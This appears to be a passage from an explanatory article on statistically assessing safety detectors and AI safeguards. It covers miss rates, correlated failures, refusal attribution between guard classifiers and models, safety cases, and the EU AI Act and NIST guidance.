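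Few hazard benchmarks are near this size. LabHazVision's hazardous images come from at most 164 scenarios, so even a perfect score would show only that the miss rate is below about 2% on similar scenarios. A group of laboratories with 40 real spills a year would need 75 years to collect 3,000.

### Missed hazards per year

To convert a miss rate into a failure rate for the whole system, an assessor multiplies:

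unnoticed hazards per year = hazardous events per year × miss rate × chance that the other safeguards also fail.

Suppose a group of warehouses has 2,000 hazardous events a year in view of its cameras, and the detector's recall is 0.95. It will miss about 2,000 × 0.05 = 100 of them. If that recall comes from a test in which the detector found 190 of 200 hazards, the 95% interval for the miss rate is 2.4% to 9%, or 48 to 180 missed events a year.

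Suppose staff inspections miss 10% of hazards. If inspectors are as likely to notice the 100 events the detector misses each year as any others, 100 × 0.10 = 10 events a year will go unnoticed. The actual number is probably higher if poor lighting and clutter make hazards harder for both the detector and the inspectors to see.

| Type of event | Events per year | Missed by detector | Missed by inspectors | Missed by both |
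|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly visible | 1,800 | 1% (18) | 4% (72) | 0.7 |
| Dimly lit or partly hidden | 200 | 41% (82) | 64% (128) | 52.5 |
| All | 2,000 | 5% (100) | 10% (200) | 53.2 |

The overall miss rates are still 5% and 10%, but about 53 events a year now go unnoticed instead of 10. The detector and inspectors miss hazards independently within each row, so the whole increase comes from having difficulty with the same type of event. In general,

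chance that both miss = m₁m₂ + covariance of m₁ and m₂,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and the covariance measures how far they rise and fall together across types of event. In this example the product is 0.005 and the covariance is 0.0216.

The assessor therefore needs the inspectors' miss rate on events that the detector missed, which here is 53% rather than 10%. The assessor can obtain such events by randomly checking unflagged footage or by staging hazards where the detector is known to do badly. Without this miss rate, the only safe assumption is that the inspections might catch none of the 100.

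A safeguard with different weaknesses helps more. If the warehouses add a gas sensor that misses 10% of events regardless of lighting, the detector and the sensor together miss about 10 events a year, the same number we get by multiplying their miss rates. But if both depend on a power supply that is down 1% of the time, they will miss about 20 more a year.

### Crediting the detector or the system

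A chatbot with a guard classifier has two safeguards, because the underlying model may refuse a harmful request that the guard lets through. Published refusal rates often combine the two. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) separates them. When a guard blocks a request, the user gets a fixed message and the model never receives the request, so an evaluator can count the guard's blocks exactly. The evaluator can then use another model to identify refusals among the remaining responses.

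Zhang and colleagues tested one guard with two models, using 100 harmful requests for each combination. They compared three test settings that gave the guard different information. The guard's share of all refusals was zero in the first setting, 41% to 45% in the second, and 99% in the third. The 99% figure is an artefact of the evaluation, because the third setting gave the guard information that no guard in service would have. In the second setting, the guard blocked 28 to 30 of the 100 requests and the model refused another 34 to 44.

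The totals can make very different guards look alike. In one comparison, two systems with the same underlying model refused 100 and 91 of 100 harmful requests. The first system's guard had blocked 99 of them, and the second's had blocked none. If the second system's operator switched to a less cautious model, the system would lose most of its protection even though its guard had not changed.

Zhang and colleagues point out that these shares divide up refusals and do not measure how much harm the guard prevents. A system whose guard contributes nothing may still be safe because its model refuses. The counts also don't measure how much the two safeguards overlap, because the model never responds to the requests that the guard blocks. Running the model on the same requests without the guard makes it possible to measure the overlap. If the whole system refuses 62 requests and the model alone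 would refuse 50, adding the guard prevents 12 answers, even if it blocks 28 requests.

### What testing can't show

Some systems have to be more reliable than any practical test could show. Suppose a flight-control program must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure to show this, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take 340 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in 1993, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year.

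Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock later asked how many miles a self-driving car would have to cover to demonstrate its reliability. If the target is less than one death per 100 million miles, then by the rule of three, the cars must drive 300 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about 14 years. A software update during that time could invalidate the earlier results, unless the developer can show that the new version is at least as safe.

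Bayesian methods can reduce the amount of testing needed by combining test results with earlier evidence, such as the system's design and the record of similar systems. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) uses a cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, and the calculation then uses the worst case consistent with it.

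Suppose the claim is that a detector's miss rate is at most 1 in 1,000, and before testing the assessor is 90% confident that it is at most 1 in 10,000. In the least favourable case, the miss rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 if the assessor is right and only just above 1 in 1,000 otherwise. After n cases without a miss, confidence in the claim is

0.9(0.9999)^n / (0.9(0.9999)^n + 0.1(0.999)^n).

This method reaches 95% confidence after about 830 cases, compared with 3,000 from testing alone. But if the earlier evidence justifies only 50% confidence, the assessor needs about 3,270 cases, which is more than testing alone requires. The method therefore depends on how well the evidence supports that initial confidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) says that justifying beliefs strong enough for the reliability wanted from self-driving cars is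 an unsolved problem.

Records from service also need enough detail to distinguish misses from false alarms. In an example by Salako and Muhammad, a safety monitor in a car decides whether to allow each planned manoeuvre or intervene. Its log of 50,000 decisions contains two false alarms and two misses. If the log recorded only "four failures", the number of misses could be anything from zero to four. Salako and Muhammad show that even deliberately cautious calculations from such incomplete records can be dangerously optimistic.

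Even the complete log does not give the monitor's recall, which depends on how many decisions required intervention. Two misses in 50,000 decisions is 0.004%, but if only 20 of those decisions required intervention, the monitor missed 10% of them. It can also be hard to decide whether an intervention was correct. If the car brakes and nothing happens, an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually by simulation.

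### Safety cases

Engineers who can't prove reliability by testing alone often write a safety case, which argues that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For a warehouse camera, the main claim might be that no more than five spills a year go unnoticed. Engineers would support this claim with test results that put an upper bound on the detector's miss rate, a separate leak sensor, an alarm for a blocked lens, and monthly staged spills to check that the system still works.

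Evidence about a system's design can reduce how much depends on the detector. Salako and Muhammad describe a self-driving car with a main system that plans its movements, a checker that can reject a plan, and a fallback that brings the car to a minimal-risk state. Nobody has to show that the main system alone is almost perfect, but the assessor still has to find out how often the main system and the checker fail together.

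Monitoring can limit the risk while evidence accumulates. Salako and Muhammad cite a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to introduce self-driving cars in stages. The operator starts with limited use, conservatively estimates the chance of safe operation over the next period, and expands use as the evidence improves. The operator of a warehouse detector might keep full inspections during the first year, then reduce them only at sites where the detector has met its target.

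One objection is that machine learning removes much of the usual design evidence. Engineers can't check a detector against a detailed specification, as they can with conventional software, because nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a spill. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) says that machine learning rules out most established methods of gaining assurance, which makes operational testing more important. Safety cases for detectors may therefore have to rely heavily on operational testing, which other evidence was supposed to supplement.

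The evidence can also look more varied than it is. If the developer used the same incomplete hazard list for the benchmark, the design review and the monthly drills, the same hazards will be missing from all three. Developers usually write their own safety cases, so they may also collect supporting evidence and neglect problems. Assurance 2.0, an approach that Salako and Muhammad discuss, tries to counter this by requiring safety cases to explicitly address "defeaters", which are reasons why the argument might be wrong. An independent reviewer could, for example, ask what happens if someone stacks boxes in front of the camera.

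These objections are a reason to examine safety cases closely, but a benchmark score is still not an adequate substitute. A safety case at least contains explicit assumptions that someone can check, such as the number of hazards per year or the independence of two safeguards.

### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, in the version on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". Providers must declare the levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The article doesn't name F1 or any other metric, set a minimum score or require confidence intervals. It mentions backup systems as a way to achieve robustness and requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

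According to the European Commission's *Recital 74*, the appropriate level of accuracy depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. The wording of Article 15 does not prevent a provider from declaring F1 alone, but a buyer would still need recall, the false-positive rate and the case counts to judge whether the accuracy is appropriate.

These duties do not apply yet. Under the Digital Omnibus amendments, published on EUR-Lex, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The amendments also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where sector-specific laws apply instead of the Act for most purposes. Those laws will eventually include requirements corresponding to Article 15. A camera sold as the safety component of a machine would therefore probably come under machinery law.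 Many laboratory cameras and guard classifiers may not count as high-risk.

Providers of high-risk systems will also need a plan for monitoring them after sale. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary, says that this duty remains after the amendments and that the Commission must publish guidance, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on arguing that AI-based safety systems in road vehicles are safe enough. Salako and Muhammad say it adapts two older standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor, and rates each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how well a driver could control it. ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but aren't good enough, such as a detector that fails to recognise a pedestrian at night. A benchmark score would be one piece of evidence in such an argument.

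The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on evaluation statistics in February 2026, which NIST's *New Report* summarises. The report distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the choice of questions. NIST compared 22 language models and found that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

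NIST asks evaluators to state which of the two they are estimating and their statistical assumptions. The report also demonstrates a model that estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability together, which can give narrower intervals if the model's additional assumptions hold. The examples use accuracy rather than F1, but the distinction applies to any score.

Other NIST documents from 2026 cover the stages before and after this analysis. NIST invited comments until 31 March on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models and agents. A March report listed by NIST describes the value of testing AI systems before deployment and a growing need to monitor them in real-world settings. In August, NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems, including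 statistical classifiers and models that process images as well as text.
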